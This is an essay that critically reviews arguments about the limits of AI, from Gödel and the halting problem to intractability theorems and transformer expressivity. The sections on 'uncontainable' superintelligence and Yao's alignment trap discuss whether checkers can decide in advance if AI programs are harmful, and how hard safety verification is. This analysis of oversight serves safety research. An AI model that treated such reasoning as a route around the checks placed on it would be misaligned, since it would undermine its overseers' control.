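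The philosopher Paul Benacerraf also pointed out a practical difficulty. To write down a system's Gödel sentence, one must understand the system's rules, and the rules of a human mind may be too complex for any human to grasp. Gödel himself concluded only, in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind surpasses any finite machine or there are mathematical problems the mind can never solve.

A limit of this kind may not be unique to machines. In a reply to Lucas, *Minds, Machines and Godel*, Whiteley (1962) gives the example "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert this sentence, but nobody concludes that their minds are of a different kind from his. Whiteley thought that Lucas's argument looked like "a kind of logical conjuring-trick".

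Alan Turing had already answered what he called the mathematical objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He observed that its supporters had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits. He added that people often give wrong answers too, and that finding a question one machine cannot answer does not show superiority over all machines, since another may be able to answer it. Lucas replied that he was asking whether minds and machines are the same, not which are superior. This is a fair philosophical answer, but it makes his argument irrelevant to the debate about risk, because how dangerous a machine is depends on what it can do, not on whether it is the same kind of thing as a mind.

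### A machine-made proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. Many mathematicians considered it the most important open problem in their field. The proof is about 17 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean.

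The maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day later in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is Mathlib's own statement of the hypothesis, which experts had already vetted, and several separately written checkers accepted the proof. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the MIT mathematician Sutherland's log of his own checks, reports that all 175,187 modules of the code passed.

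Nobody can now credibly claim that AI cannot do first-rate mathematics, but how much it can do alone is a separate question. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated work, according to a Quanta Magazine report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. By contrast, most of the hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt.

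The proof leaves the philosophical argument unchanged. Gödel's theorem never prevented a machine from finding proofs that exist within a formal system such as Lean's logic. If that logic is consistent, it still has a Gödel sentence that it cannot prove, and Lucas conceded in 1961 that machines might be better than people at almost everything else. But the proof does show that the limit he described matters little in practice, since it was no obstacle to solving the most famous problem in mathematics.

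The verification also bears on Lucas's claim that people can step outside a system to judge whether it is consistent. Two of the checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. That proof relies on set theory, so the assurance comes from outside the checkers, as Lucas would expect. But because the proof is formal, a computer can check it as well as a person can.

Some critics of the result now focus on understanding rather than performance. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that mathematicians should be able to grasp and share a proof, and that its special value is that people can in principle check it without having to trust anyone. Some months earlier, Avigad (2026) had made a related point in *Mathematical Understanding*, that mathematicians want understanding as well as true statements. Alpöge released no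 readable paper. He first said the written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted that this was a joke. The real figure is about 60,000, as Landymore reported in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This is a serious objection to treating the proof as a finished piece of mathematics. It has no bearing on whether AI can solve problems that people cannot. It also gives little reason to worry less about risk, because a system that gets correct results by methods nobody can follow is, if anything, harder to supervise.

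Others have replaced the old claim with a new one. Less than a week after the announcement, a fellow researcher told the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström that AI lacks genuine creativity because no AI has come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, called this moving the goalposts. The new claim may be true for now, but hardly any human mathematician has posed a question that good either.

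### Complex systems and "AI without fear"

Lucas did not address whether AI is dangerous, but Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (2022). They start from the mathematics of complex systems, which they define as systems whose behaviour depends on more than their last few steps and which lose information when averaged over. They hold that no mathematical model can reliably predict such a system, that the human brain is one, and that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain in software. They conclude that AGI is impossible, and so is any AI that exceeds human intelligence and takes over.

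Landgrebe and Smith describe this as mathematically impossible, like writing a program that solves the halting problem. But they give no comparable proof, as Rapaport (2023) points out in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*. Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, finds that they repeatedly write of "existing" mathematics or "known" types of model. That wording supports the claim that nobody knows how to model the brain, but not the claim that nobody ever could. To support the stronger claim, they argue that the necessary revolution in mathematics will not happen, and cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as authorities. Bar-Hillel had reasoned in the same way, from what nobody could yet program to what nobody could imagine programming.

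Rapaport's other main objection is that AGI does not require a perfect model of a brain. AI researchers mostly want a system that gets results within the range of human ability, by whatever means. People also act on incomplete models of the world and make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to have the kind of reliability a mathematical proof provides, but no human driver meets that standard. A car that caused fewer serious accidents than people do would be useful even if it didn't meet that standard either.

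They come closest to a general argument when they claim that even an approximate model of a complex system will fail because its errors grow exponentially. This growth does limit long-range prediction, and it is why weather forecasts become useless after a couple of weeks. But forecasters start again each day from new measurements, and today's forecast is still useful. A machine that keeps observing its surroundings can correct its errors in the same way, as a person does when crossing a busy street.

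One of their predictions has already failed. They wrote that it was impossible even to begin collecting the data needed to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any given conversation. Language models trained on internet text now converse on almost any subject, imperfectly but well enough for most purposes, though their developers never wrote down a mathematical theory of conversation.

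Even a sound version of the argument would not fully support the subtitle. It would rule out a takeover by machines with general intelligence, but not harm from narrower systems, such as a program that helps someone break into computers. Landgrebe and Smith accept that narrow systems work.

### From the halting problem to uncontainable AI

A theorem about programs has also served the opposite conclusion, that powerful AI is beyond anyone's control. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, the question of whether any given program will ever stop. Suppose that such a program, H, existed. One could then write a program D that takes the code of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own code, and does the opposite. If the answer is yes, D loops for ever, and if the answer is no, D stops. Now give D its own code. If H answers that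 D stops, D loops, and if H answers that D loops, D stops. H is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. (Theorists have since used the same device, a diagonal argument, to argue that language models must hallucinate.)

In *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this result to an AI safeguard that would check in advance whether running a program would harm people. For any program P that only calculates, one can write a new program that runs P and then does something harmful if P ever stops. The new program causes harm exactly when P stops. A checker that was always right about harm would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

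Rice's theorem generalises the point. No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Brcic and Yampolskiy call the theorem an ideal tool for proving limits on AI, within its assumptions, but their table lists "uncontainability" as proved without stating any conditions.

The theorem, however, rules out only a checker that answers correctly for every possible program. Engineers can use a checker that sometimes returns "don't know", and run only the programs it approves. In the example, the new program contains a harmful routine, and the undecidable question is whether the program will ever reach that routine. Engineers don't need to answer that question, because a checker can reject every program that contains the routine, though it will also reject some that would never have used it.

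The Linux operating system already does this. It lets users load small programs into its core, but a checker first rejects any that it cannot show will finish. The two certified checkers of the Riemann proof are another example. Rice's theorem implies that no method can determine, for every program, whether it would ever accept a false proof. But the developers only had to prove that their own two programs never would, and they could design them with that in mind.

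Proving a language model safe is difficult mainly because nobody has a precise definition of harm to people, and because whether a piece of text does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next. Undecidability is not the main difficulty here either, since a model with a cap on the length of its output always stops.

### The alignment trap

A more recent argument relies mainly on intractability. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) offers five proofs that nobody can make highly capable AI safe through machine learning. It begins with a paradox that the proofs are supposed to confirm. Developers use machine learning because they cannot list all the rules for good behaviour, but to teach a system those rules they need examples that cover every case, and they would need the list to produce those examples.

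Networks learn to read handwriting by generalising from incomplete examples, with some errors, even though nobody can list every way of writing a letter. The same reasoning would imply that they cannot learn this at all. The paradox is therefore an argument against perfect safety, which is how Yao states the conclusion, and does not establish how close to perfect a system can come.

Another of the proofs concludes that the safe ways for a system to behave take up zero volume among all the possible ways, so finding one is like hitting an infinitely thin target. This would be decisive if developers chose a system's behaviour at random. The whole numbers also take up zero length on the number line, yet people find them easily because they don't pick points at random.

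Yao extends the results to systems that may make a small proportion of errors, and reasonably argues that society will tolerate fewer errors as AI becomes more powerful. But Yao also assumes that a system counts as safe only if someone has proved that it will not cause a catastrophe on any possible input. Yao finds that verification under that standard is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in the worst case. Yao adds that checking a powerful system could take longer than the age of the universe.

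CoNP-completeness alone does not establish that verification time must grow exponentially. The usual reason for expecting such growth was the exponential time hypothesis, which has since been refuted. The refutation has not made verification quick in practice, but developers can try to build systems that are easier to check than the worst case. Yao lists three ways forward: limit the capability of AI systems to a level at which people can still verify them, accept some risk that nobody can eliminate, or invent methods of ensuring safety that do not depend on this kind of verification.

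## The claimed proof that human-level AI is intractable

Yao used intractability to argue that nobody can make a powerful AI safe through machine learning. The year before, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, mostly cognitive scientists and computer scientists, had used it to argue that machine learning cannot feasibly produce a human-level AI at all. Their paper, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), claims a formal proof that creating such systems "is intrinsically computationally intractable".

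Van Rooij, Guest and their colleagues accept that the mind may be a form of computation, so a machine could match it in principle. They argue that building such a machine is infeasible in practice, contrary to AI companies' forecasts that AGI is close and inevitable. They also wanted to stop fellow cognitive scientists from treating AI systems as models of the mind. Radboud University, where van Rooij and Guest work, issued a press release about the result.

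### Dr. Ingenia's task

The article describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under much better conditions than any real engineer. Ingenia wants to build a human-like AI from examples, each of which pairs a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors or irrelevant detail, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet.

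To turn this into mathematics, van Rooij and colleagues write each situation s as a string of n bits and each behaviour as a shorter or longer string of fixed length. The examples come from a probability distribution D, which determines how often each pair turns up. For every situation, some set B_s of the possible behaviours B counts as human-like. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to take samples from D and find a program A, no longer than a given limit K, such that

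Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that the program does something human-like in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is the margin by which the program must beat it. Suppose there are 1,024 possible behaviours and 8 of them are human-like in each situation. Random guessing succeeds about 0.8% of the time, so if the margin is one percentage point, a program that succeeds 1.8% of the time would pass.

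Ingenia only has to find such a program with some probability δ(n), not on every attempt. Both ε and δ may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Van Rooij and colleagues also assume that every candidate program runs quickly, so any difficulty must lie in finding the program rather than running it. They reason that if a task this easy is intractable, the real one must be at least as hard.

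### The proof

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. A problem is in NP if a fast method can check any proposed solution to it. Satisfiability is in NP because anyone can plug proposed values for the variables into the formula and see whether it comes out true. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every problem in NP. Most theorists believe that no fast method exists for any NP-hard problem, but nobody has proved it, and this open question is known as P versus NP.

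The proof goes through a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The inputs are again strings of n bits, but each has a one-bit answer, and one of two cases is guaranteed to hold:

- **Perfect:** some fast program no longer than k gives the right answer every time.
- **Chance:** no program that short, however slow, is right noticeably more than half the time.

An excess over one half counts as noticeable if it is greater than 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With n = 1,000 and c = 1/2, this threshold is about one in three billion. The task is to tell from samples which case holds.

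Since the two cases are so far apart, one might expect this to be easy. But Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that it is NP-hard, which settled a question that had been open for about thirty years. Van Rooij and colleagues use this result to prove what they call the Ingenia theorem:

1. Suppose that some fast method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat its inputs as situations, its one-bit answers as behaviours and k as the size limit, and give M the samples.
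3. Run M many times, test each program it produces on fresh samples, and keep the best one.
4. In the perfect case, a good program exists, so M will sometimes find one that beats chance. If it succeeds in one run out of a hundred, 500 runs will all fail less than 1% of the time.
5. In the chance case, no program within the size limit can beat chance noticeably, so even the best one will score about one half.
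6. The best score therefore reveals which case holds. This gives a fast method for an NP-hard problem, and so for every problem in NP.

M cannot exist if some NP problems have no fast randomized method, an assumption theorists write as NP ⊄ BPP. It must cover randomized methods because this procedure and Hirahara's proof both use random choices. The Ingenia theorem is therefore conditional on NP ⊄ BPP, which is slightly stronger than P ≠ NP and also widely believed.

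Hirahara's hard instances are also unlike anything an engineer would meet. In the perfect case, the right answer is the parity of certain input bits, the kind of function used to show the limits of perceptrons. Hirahara notes that standard algebra quickly finds a rule that fits the data. The hard part is deciding whether a short enough program can express that rule. An engineer who could exceed the size limit by buying more memory would have no trouble with these instances. Van Rooij and colleagues let Ingenia buy more memory, but they treat this as a new problem with a larger size limit, K, which has its own hard instances. Other results suggest that some patterns are hard to learn even without a tight size limit, but they depend on assumptions about cryptography.

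### "Decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades or so is "astronomically unlikely to be anything like a human mind", and that claims that AGI is inevitable in the foreseeable future are therefore false and misleading. They apply the same conclusion to general abilities such as language, reasoning and perception. They also argue that engineers could not build a mind piece by piece, because fast methods for building and combining the pieces would together form a fast solution to the whole problem, which the theorem rules out.

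They expected readers to object that existing AI systems work rather well. They reply that developers' methods finish in a reasonable time, so whatever those methods produce cannot be a solution to an intractable problem. It can only be a "decoy", which seems human in casual use but departs from human behaviour in exponentially many situations. As support, they cite studies in which an AI's likeness to people disappeared under stricter tests. They add that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

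Stricter testing is good advice, but this reply could dismiss any success as the result of a weak test. It also fits poorly with the theorem's own standard, which is only slightly better than chance. Language models predict the next word in human-written text far better than chance, and so does a simple table of common word pairs. This is hard to reconcile with the article's statement that today's systems fail to meet even that low standard. It doesn't refute the theorem, however, which is about how the difficulty grows as situations get longer.

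Van Rooij and colleagues are right that something can be possible in principle and still be infeasible. They also argue that anyone who calls AGI inevitable should be able to produce a fast method that provably finds it. That demand is fair if "inevitable" is meant literally, but most forecasts of AGI are judgements of likelihood, which don't require a proof.

### Human behaviour and arbitrary data

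The main flaw is in the link between the theorem and human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, points out that the article uses D for two different things. When it introduces AI-by-Learning, D is the distribution of situations and human behaviours, but in the proof, D can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly.

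Step 2 depends on the second meaning, because it gives the learning method data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which have nothing to do with people. A method that was excellent at learning human behaviour might fail on such data, in which case its existence would imply nothing about NP.

The proof works if D can be any distribution, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a short, fast program can produce. Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, notes that theorists have long known that some such patterns are unlearnable. If D has to be human behaviour, the theorem would be about AGI, but the article does not prove it.

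Guerzhoy tests the argument on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The proof uses no fact about D except that a computer can sample from it quickly, so every step remains equally valid if photographs replace human situations and labels replace human behaviours. It would follow that learning to classify ImageNet is intractable, yet a neural network learned to do this well in 2012. Guerzhoy adds that the proof would also make a simpler task intractable, that of learning whether an image's average brightness is above or below the midpoint of the scale.

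This again confuses the worst case with the actual case. Satisfiability is NP-complete, but this doesn't make any particular formula hard. Formulas with only two variables in each clause, for instance, can be solved quickly. Similarly, the Ingenia theorem shows that some distributions are hard to learn, but not that human behaviour is one of them.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can use. People playing chess make legal moves, and people writing English rarely produce random strings of letters. Van Rooij has stressed that the proof allows only distributions that a computer can sample quickly. Guerzhoy answers that this still includes plenty of data unlike anything people produce. One example is the output of a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it.

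The same gap undermines the claim that Ingenia's task is easier than the real one. The article assumes cleaner data and a lower standard for success, but it also requires the learning method to work on every distribution, while a real engineer needs it to work on only one. Nobody has shown that, taken together, these conditions make the task easier, so the theorem doesn't give a lower bound on the difficulty of building AGI.

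### Could someone repair the proof?

A corrected proof would need a mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would then have to show that data fitting this definition are hard to learn.

One possible route starts from the fact that people can carry out algorithms. A person can encrypt a message by hand using a secret key, and no learner could predict the result from examples that don't include the key. Guerzhoy finds this uninteresting as a limit on AI, and another person couldn't predict the result either. More ordinary algorithms may be easier to learn than their outputs suggest. A learner can pick up one step at a time if the examples include the working as well as the answer, and it may hardly need to learn from outputs at all if they include code for the algorithm.

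A proof would also have to deal with inductive bias, a learning method's built-in tendency to favour some patterns over others. Despite the no-free-lunch theorems, a suitable bias can help enormously on a particular problem. For example, the network that learned ImageNet had a design suited to images. There may be no good bias for learning human behaviour, or nobody may ever find one, but Guerzhoy knows of no proof of either.

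Guerzhoy's reply came out in 2026 in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which had published the original article. He doesn't claim that AGI is feasible, and he hasn't shown that human behaviour is learnable. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable, and he leaves open whether someone could prove a better version of their theorem.

Van Rooij and colleagues do not seem to have answered him in print. Van Rooij and Guest continue to make their wider case about cognitive science. In an article from Radboud University, they and other researchers warn against trying to automate the field, and compare AI models to tide tables, which predicted high and low water long before anyone could explain the tides. This point about explanation could be right even if AGI turned out to be easy to build.

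Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, later credited van Rooij and colleagues with stating their argument formally, which allowed him to find the flaw. He sorted well-known arguments against language models by the kind of limit they invoke. He found that many that seem to be about what a model could ever represent are actually about what it could learn from a feasible amount of data, and that even the arguments precise enough to formalise are far from proven.

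Guerzhoy also raises a puzzle about evolution. If no physical process can feasibly produce human-level language, it is hard to explain how people came to exist, unless P equals NP or an exponentially unlikely event happened on Earth. He therefore thinks that assuming P ≠ NP may beg the question in this debate. His reply to the Ingenia theorem suggests a less drastic answer, that a problem may be hard in the worst case but manageable in the case of evolution. The example of evolution also doesn't show that machine learning will succeed, because evolution didn't work by learning from recordings of human behaviour.

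### Conditional limits after October 2026

The Ingenia theorem assumes only that some NP problems have no fast randomized algorithm. Other limits on AI rested on stronger assumptions. Some used the exponential time hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, and others used its strong form, SETH. Researchers could already solve 3-SAT with n variables in 2^(cn) steps for some c below 1. Under ETH, c cannot get arbitrarily close to zero, and under SETH, the smallest possible c rises towards 1 as longer clauses are allowed.

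The algorithms that AI systems found in October 2026 run in 2^(o(n)) steps, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than n. For any constant c above zero, they therefore take fewer than 2^(cn) steps once n is large enough. Anthropic's algorithm also counts all the solutions of a 3-SAT formula, which is harder than finding out whether one exists. OpenAI's algorithm can also count the solutions of formulas with longer clauses.

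These algorithms don't settle P versus NP, because an algorithm's running time can grow more slowly than exponentially but still faster than any polynomial. For example, with 10,000 variables, a method that needs 2^√n steps would take about 10³⁰ steps, or 40 trillion years at a billion steps per second. A method that needs n³ steps would finish in about 17 minutes.

One of the limits on AI that lost support is a bound on how fast a computer can calculate attention, the operation by which a transformer relates each piece of a text to the others. The standard method compares every pair of pieces, so a text of 100,000 pieces needs about 10 billion comparisons. Its running time is quadratic, meaning that doubling the length quadruples the work. In 2023 Josh Alman and Zhao Song proved that if the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH) is true, no method can compute attention accurately in substantially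 less than quadratic time when the numbers involved are large enough. For smaller numbers, they gave a method that takes nearly linear time.

Like the bound on edit distance, the quadratic bound lost its support when SETH was refuted, but nobody has shown it to be false. The bound only ever concerned the computation needed to run language models, not what they can do, and developers were already using that much computation.

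Limits on learning were affected too. *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* concerns circuits built from AND and OR gates, with no NOT gates. It appeared in July 2026, three months before the assumption it relies on was disproved.

A similar problem is deciding whether a circuit of a given size can match an incomplete table of inputs and outputs, which is a basic form of learning from examples. Theorists first showed that this problem was hard assuming ETH. Hirahara then proved in the same 2022 paper that it is NP-hard, so the case for its difficulty no longer depended on ETH when the refutation came four years later.

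| Limit | Unproved assumption | After October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting by comparisons takes about n log n steps | None | Stands |
| No program solves the halting problem | None | Stands |
| Ingenia theorem | NP has no fast randomized method | Stands, for arbitrary data |
| Matching an incomplete table with a small circuit is hard | NP has no fast randomized method | Stands |
| Accurate attention takes quadratic time when the numbers are large | SETH | Lost this support |
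| Learning monotone circuits is hard | ETH | Lost this support |

So the refutation doesn't affect the Ingenia theorem. It does weaken van Rooij and colleagues' claim that scaling up to situations of human complexity would take an "astronomical" amount of time and data, because the case for exponential growth rested on ETH, as did Yao's argument about verification times. Guerzhoy's objection doesn't depend on ETH, and it would apply even if someone proved P ≠ NP.

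### A refutation that is also easy to overstate

The new algorithms do no better than exhaustive search on formulas of any realistic size. Szeider's threshold of 2^131071 applies to an improved version of OpenAI's algorithm. The main version does better only on formulas with at least 2^(10^10) variables, a number about three billion digits long. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) puts the threshold for Anthropic's algorithm at more than 10^10000 variables, compared with about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

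Coverage of the refutation could therefore overstate what is possible, just as coverage of limits results could overstate what is impossible. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that ETH was a conjecture, not a law, and that refuting it would not prove that P equals NP or provide a practical shortcut for every hard problem. Someone who saw only the headline could easily have got the opposite impression.

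ETH concerns the worst case as formulas grow without limit, so it had little bearing on ordinary formulas even while most theorists believed it. Engineers routinely use satisfiability solvers to check chip designs, often on formulas with hundreds of thousands of variables or more. The solvers work on these formulas because the formulas have structure that the hardest ones lack. They already worked well before ETH was refuted, and the refutation hasn't made them faster.

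## The claimed proof that AI agents cannot do complex tasks

In *Hallucination Stations* (2025), Varin Sikka of Stanford University and Vishal Sikka of the company Vianai Systems argued that language models cannot carry out tasks beyond a certain complexity, or check whether anyone else has carried them out correctly. They applied this to agents too, meaning systems that use a language model to do things like book travel or file taxes with little supervision. Their claim was about systems that people already use, whereas van Rooij and colleagues' theorem from the year before was about whether anyone could feasibly build a human-like AI. *Hallucination Stations* is only a few pages long, but WIRED and Futurism both covered it.

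### The argument

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. For a text of N tokens, attention compares about N² pairs of tokens, and each comparison takes about d multiplications, so the total is roughly N²·d multiplications.

The number of operations a model performs depends on the length of the prompt, not on how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka ran Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on prompts of 17 tokens, including a request to explain renewable energy and an algebra puzzle. The model performed exactly 109,243,372,873 operations each time.

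No machine can finish a task in fewer steps than the task requires. Sikka and Sikka conclude that a language model cannot correctly do a task that needs more than N²·d steps. According to their Theorem 1, a language model or an agent "will unavoidably hallucinate" if given a prompt of N tokens that contains a task of complexity "O(n³) or higher", where n is less than N. O(n³) means that the number of steps grows no faster than n³, ignoring constant factors. The proof cites Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns's 1965 time hierarchy theorem, which shows that computers with more time can solve more problems.

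Sikka and Sikka define "hallucinate" unusually broadly, counting even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident, without properly carrying out the task. They also don't consider a model that admits it cannot do what the prompt asks.

### The cost of one token

The main error is treating N²·d as the limit on computation for a whole answer, when it is the amount needed to produce a single token. The paper describes each token of the answer as the result of a separate calculation of this size. By that description, a model that writes T tokens does at least T·N²·d computation. In practice, models store earlier results, which reduces the computation for each further token, but the total still grows with every token they write.

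In yonkeltron's forum thread about the paper, a commenter called hwayne compared the argument to saying that a processor cannot sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle. A processor cannot sort a list in one cycle, but it can do so over many cycles.

No real model can write for ever. If its developer caps the number of tokens in an answer, the model can do only a limited amount of computation, and some tasks will need more. This part of the argument is sound, but it applies equally to any computer with a deadline and to any person.

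The formula is also a poor estimate of the budget. Llama's width is 3,072, so for 17 tokens N²·d comes to about 890,000 operations, while Sikka and Sikka measured 109 billion. On a short prompt, most of the operations come from multiplying by the model's weights, which the formula leaves out. Llama has about 3.2 billion weights, and each takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token. For 17 tokens that makes about 109 billion operations, matching the measurement. The paper mentions operations of this kind but drops them on the grounds that N is usually much larger than d.

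Even with the low estimate and a single token, the theorem doesn't follow for cubic tasks. If n is less than N, then n³ is less than N³, and N³ is at most N²·d when the prompt has no more than d tokens. So, ignoring constant factors, every cubic task in a prompt of up to 3,072 tokens fits within the budget it supposedly exceeds.

### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

Hartmanis and Stearns proved that if one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, some problem is solvable within the larger limit but not the smaller one. The proof constructs such a problem with a diagonal argument, much like Turing's for the halting problem. The constructed problem is to take a program's code, run the program on that code for the shorter time limit, and give the opposite answer. Any program that always finishes within the shorter limit gives the wrong answer on at least one input, its own code.

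This establishes that hard problems exist, but not that any familiar task is one of them. To show that a particular task needs n³ steps, someone has to prove a lower bound for it, and computer scientists have very few strong lower bounds. The running time of a known algorithm isn't a lower bound, because a faster algorithm may exist. Matrix multiplication, one of the paper's main examples, takes n³ steps by the textbook method, but in 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about n^2.81 steps, and later researchers have brought the exponent below 2.4.

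### Multiplying matrices

Suppose someone asks a model to multiply two 100-by-100 matrices. The textbook method takes 100³, or one million, multiplications. Together the matrices have 20,000 entries, so at one token per entry, N is at least 20,000. With d at 3,072, N²·d is about 1.2 trillion operations, more than a million times what the textbook method takes. The model performs that many operations to produce just the first token of the answer, which has 10,000 entries.

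Larger matrices don't help the argument. Two n by n matrices take up at least 2n² tokens, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³ for every n. When the matrices are written out in the prompt, the paper's computation budget is always large enough for the textbook method.

Sikka and Sikka state the limit for matrices whose dimensions exceed the size of the model's vocabulary, the set of different tokens it uses. They don't explain why vocabulary size matters. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and two matrices with that many rows and columns would have about 33 billion entries. The largest models they mention can take in only about a million tokens, so a model would fail at this task because the matrices would not fit in its input.

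A model with enough operations to compute the product may still get it wrong, even in the first row. The 1.2 trillion operations follow a fixed pattern, with weights trained to predict text, and the model cannot simply redirect them to the multiplication. Having enough operations therefore doesn't show whether the model will succeed, though having too few would prove that it must fail.

### Listing strings and checking routes

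Another of the paper's examples is the task of listing every string of k tokens drawn from a set of n. With n = 2 and k = 10, there are 1,024 strings, or about 10,000 tokens of text, which current models can write in one answer. With k = 100, there are about 10³⁰ strings, too many for any machine to write. The number of strings is n^k, which takes fewer than k multiplications to compute, yet the paper also claims that a model cannot give this number.

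In the third example, one agent has to verify another's claim to have found the shortest route for a salesperson who must visit each of 20 cities and return home. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes. Sikka and Sikka assume that the checker may not use bounds, heuristics or approximations, so it has to compare every route.

Checkers outside the paper don't follow that rule. In 1962 Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that finds the shortest route by building up paths city by city. For each set of cities visited so far and each possible last stop, it keeps only the shortest path. For 20 cities this takes roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do easily. Other programs calculate a lower bound on the length of any route, and if the claimed route matches it, that route is the shortest. In 2006 researchers used bounds of this kind to prove that a route through 85,900 points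 was the shortest.

In the forum thread, hwayne also objected that the paper confuses solving a problem with checking the solution, since many hard problems have solutions that are easy to check. The objection is good in general but doesn't settle the salesperson example. Adding up the distances is enough to check that a route is under 500 kilometres, but checking that no shorter route exists is much harder, and no known method is fast in the worst case. Sikka and Sikka are right about that difficulty, but it isn't specific to language models.

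The objection is much stronger against the paper's general claim that checking the answer to a cubic-time task also takes cubic time. Rūsiņš Freivalds gave a counterexample in the 1970s using matrix multiplication. His method checks whether A times B equals C by choosing a random column r of zeros and ones, multiplying B by r and then A by the result, and comparing this with C times r. For 100 by 100 matrices, the check takes at most 30,000 multiplications instead of a million. It catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so twenty repetitions will miss an error less than once in a million.

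### What a transformer cannot do in one pass

Some sound theorems are close to the one Sikka and Sikka wanted, but they concern how many steps must be done in sequence, not the total amount of work. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer can do many computations in parallel, but a longer input doesn't get more layers. If a task needs a chain of steps that grows with the input, with each step depending on the one before, the model may run out of layers.

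Given a list of instructions for rearranging five cups in a row, a person would find out where the cups end up by following the instructions one by one. Combining neighbouring instructions in parallel saves time, but even this takes more rounds as the list gets longer. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) describes the limits of transformers in terms of TC⁰, a class of problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve. A transformer that answers immediately can solve only problems in TC⁰. Most theorists believe that the cup problem lies outside TC⁰, as does finding out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets, but nobody has proved this, so the limit for these tasks is conditional on it.

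A chain of thought gets round this limit, because each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next pass. The cup problem becomes easy if the model writes down the arrangement after every instruction. How much this helps depends on the length of the chain of thought compared with the length n of the input:

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
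| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most slightly more, and probably still not the one-way streets |
| About n | Also the cup problem, and anything else that needs only a fixed amount of memory |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Every problem in P, and no others |

P, as in P versus NP, is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that is at most a fixed power of n. It includes cubic problems of the kind that are impossible according to Theorem 1. Merrill and Sabharwal published their result almost two years before *Hallucination Stations*, which doesn't cite it.

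Their result shows only that, for each problem in P, some transformer with suitable weights and a slightly idealised design can solve it. It doesn't show that training would find those weights. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for so many steps is probably intractable in practice. For a program that takes t steps, the constructions known at the time could need on the order of t² tokens. Li, Svete and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Representing Algorithms with Chain-of-Thought Transformers*, reduced this to about t·(log t)² for three modified kinds of transformer. For a million steps, that means roughly 400 million tokens instead of a trillion, ignoring constant factors.

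Experiments support the theory where it makes exact predictions. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on a version of the cup problem with 60 possible answers. Models that wrote out the running arrangement solved it at every length tested, up to 128 instructions. When the researchers erased this written work before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained to answer without writing anything out did well on short lists, but their accuracy dropped sharply on longer ones. Models with more layers stayed accurate on longer lists than those with fewer.

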